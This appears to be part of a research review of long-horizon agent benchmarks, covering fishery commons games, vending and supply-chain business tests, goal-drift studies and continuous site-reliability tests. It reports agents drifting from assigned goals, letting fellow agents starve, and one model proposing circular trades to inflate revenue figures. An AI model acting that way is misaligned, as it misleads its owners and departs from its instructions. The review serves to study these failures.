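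Some of these failures probably had little to do with missing skill. Piatti and colleagues found that groups lasted significantly longer when a prompt made agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, one of the models in BioBlue. In the standard fishery, GPT-4o mini did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, which lasted all 12 months, but it did about as well with the extra prompt. The prompt may supply part of the reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) stopped the agents from communicating and changed only their reasoning steps. Agents that worked out a division of labour from the shared situation gained a total of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

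### What newer models score

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a second condition to the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. The agents therefore have to preserve both the lake's fish stock and one another. In some runs they could also write and vote on laws, such as catch limits. The table gives the share of five runs in which each model succeeded when fish were plentiful.

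| Model | Lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent left | Lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved | Same, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

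With only five runs per model, differences of 20 points mean little. These figures also can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because of the required catch. Still, not all newer models succeed, and they fail in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished and the lake stayed healthy, but it let most of its fellow agents starve, a failure that a test measuring only the lake would have missed.

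Laws raised the average success rate from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 0% to 80%, so its agents could evidently sustain the lake once they could bind one another with laws.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score is weak evidence that it can plan ahead, because its figures fit a group in which every agent takes exactly 7 units each round. That rule works in a lake that can always hold 100 units. In a second version of the game, the capacity gradually falls to 65, and the group can survive only by catching extra fish early and saving them. GPT-5.4 Mini failed all five runs of this version because it didn't plan far enough ahead for the change. Each run ended after eight rounds, about when taking 7 units each would empty the lake.

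In a third version, the lake cannot feed all five agents, so the group has to remove a member, let one starve or draw on reserves. Only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation. The agents often proposed laws to exile a member but usually voted them down. Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5%, as did giving the group savings at the start.

A researcher needs to know whether success was possible before blaming agents for such failures. To check this, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates what a single planner controlling all the agents could have sustained. This is similar to checking whether a water tank's maintainable set is empty before criticising its operator.

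Incentives also affect performance. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of money that doubles each round up to a limit, and they also earn a share of whatever they leave in it. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point and loses 0.75, so it has little incentive to take more. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

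Borah then made one agent a "king", who acts last and can take everything that remains. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. In the surviving runs that Borah examines for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. This is sensible for an agent that wants money and knows when the game ends. Lasting 12 rounds is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep the pool going in a game with no known end.

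### Business tests reward accumulation

Some of the longest tests put an agent in charge of a business. In the best known, Vending-Bench (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, over more than 20 million tokens (word fragments) per run. According to the abstract that Pihlakas and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. As in BioBlue, these failures had no clear connection with a full context window.

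The agent running the machine has to maintain a stock of drinks and keep money in the bank, but it is scored on how much money it ends up with. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes this as the usual way to score simulated businesses, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) finds that tests of selling agents in online shops, a supermarket and vending machines mainly measure accumulated economic outcomes.

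A high score in such a test shows that an agent can stay competent for a long time, which maintaining a condition also requires, but it does not show that the agent can exercise restraint. If the owner wants the machine to bring in about £50 a day and never run out of water, an agent that doubled the price of water in a heatwave would fail the owner but do better on the benchmark.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) comes closer to testing restraint. Six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, and those using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earn by far the most. Under pressure to improve its performance figures, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades that made revenue or income look higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The profit score alone would not have revealed this difference, because both models are good at maximising profit. However, refusing a dishonest trade does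 not show that an agent would stop when it had enough.

### Staying with an assigned goal

In studies of goal drift, the condition to maintain is the agent's adherence to its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one. They measured how far each agent's behaviour moved from a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pushed them towards another goal, though some drifted much more than others.

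Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause and found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their context gets longer. This evidence, which comes from a different task, supports the self-imitation explanation of BioBlue's results. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on their work and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

An agent can have low drift whatever its goal is. If it is told to make as much profit as possible and pursues only that for a year, it has not drifted. Goal-drift tests can therefore show whether an agent keeps to its goal, but not whether it would respect an upper limit that its goal doesn't include.

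### Keeping software running

Keeping an online service working is a realistic maintenance task, because faults keep appearing and engineers have to keep fixing them. Most tests turn this ongoing work into separate tasks with an end state, each of which introduces one fault and finishes when the agent has dealt with it. In *SREGym* (2026), an agent called Stratus, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed 78.5% of the faults under the better of two conditions. With the cheaper model Kimi K2.5, it fixed about 40%.

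In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the continuous version. They introduced about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, quadrupling the rate from beginning to end, then watched for another half hour. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the test removed it. They did not tell the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes, the agent could read the alerts, investigate and act, and it kept its notes from one turn to the next. In temporal logic terms, its task was to repeatedly restore the service within a deadline.

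A third of the main score is for linking a fault to the right alerts, a third for finding its cause, and a third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A method with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more and more reports but took few extra actions, unlike what one would expect from a runaway maximiser.

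The score does not measure whether the service works, which is the condition users care about. Tian and colleagues measured this by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with the number in a run where nobody intervened. In six of the 18 combinations of method and language model, more requests failed or were slow with the agent than without it, although the difference was 3% or less in two of these. The largest improvement, a reduction of about 23%, came from a combination that scored only 21 and had no confirmed repairs. Failed and slow requests are therefore a better measure of how well an agent maintains a service than its diagnoses are.

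The drop in success rate from 40% in SREGym to 2% in SRE-Marathon can't be attributed to continuous work alone. Agents in SREGym had up to 30 minutes for one fault, whereas those in SRE-Marathon had at most 12 minutes and faced about six faults at once. Tian and colleagues chose this load to stress the agents rather than to imitate a normal hour, and they used two relatively cheap models. In shorter runs with five faults, one agent dealt completely with 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full test, though those runs also differed in other ways. The agents were often too slow. In one case, Claude Code identified the faulty service but tried three other fixes first. It made the correct repair about two minutes before the fault's time ran out, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

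### Telling the causes apart

An agent that lets a level climb out of range may lack the skill to control it, have learned a habit of maximising, have misunderstood an unclear instruction, or be repeating itself. None of the existing tests separates these causes, but a modified version of two-aim homeostasis could. The researcher would remove the reward for consumption, since it gives the agent a reason to add more, and then make one change at a time.

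| Change | Weak skill | Habit of maximising | Unclear instruction | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the range and say that more is not better | Still fails | Still fails | Succeeds | Still fails |
| Show only the current state, not the history | Still fails | Level still too high | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Let the levels rise by themselves, and allow the agent only to lower them | Errs in both directions | Level too high | Could err either way | Level too low |

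The last change matters most because it distinguishes escalation from maximising. In BioBlue, an agent that repeats or escalates its actions pushes the level up, as a maximiser would. If the agent can only lower the level, escalating pushes it below the range, whereas a maximiser does too little and leaves it too high.

In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) plans several related experiments: hiding the history, repeating the instructions at intervals, replacing talk of rewards with talk of penalties, and inserting a runaway episode into the history of an agent that had been behaving well. He notes that hiding the history may not be enough, because an agent that sees a level far out of range might infer that it is supposed to push the level further.

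The causes can also combine, so researchers should measure how much each change reduces the failures rather than expect any one change to eliminate them. For example, a firm enough instruction may override a habit.

The same agents should also attempt a maximising task of similar difficulty. The regrowing stock from the sustainability task would work better than telling them to raise a level as far as possible, which they could do by naming a huge number. One group could try to harvest as much as possible over 100 steps, and another could try to keep the stock between 12 and 16 units, which takes a harvest of about 4 a step. The researcher would score each group by how far it got from random play towards the best possible policy. Agents with weak skills should do badly at both tasks, while agents that habitually maximise should do well at the first and badly at the second.

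Finally, researchers should run each test with and without a programming tool. If an agent fails when it has to choose every number itself but succeeds by writing a short controller, it can work out how to maintain the condition and only has trouble doing so step by step.
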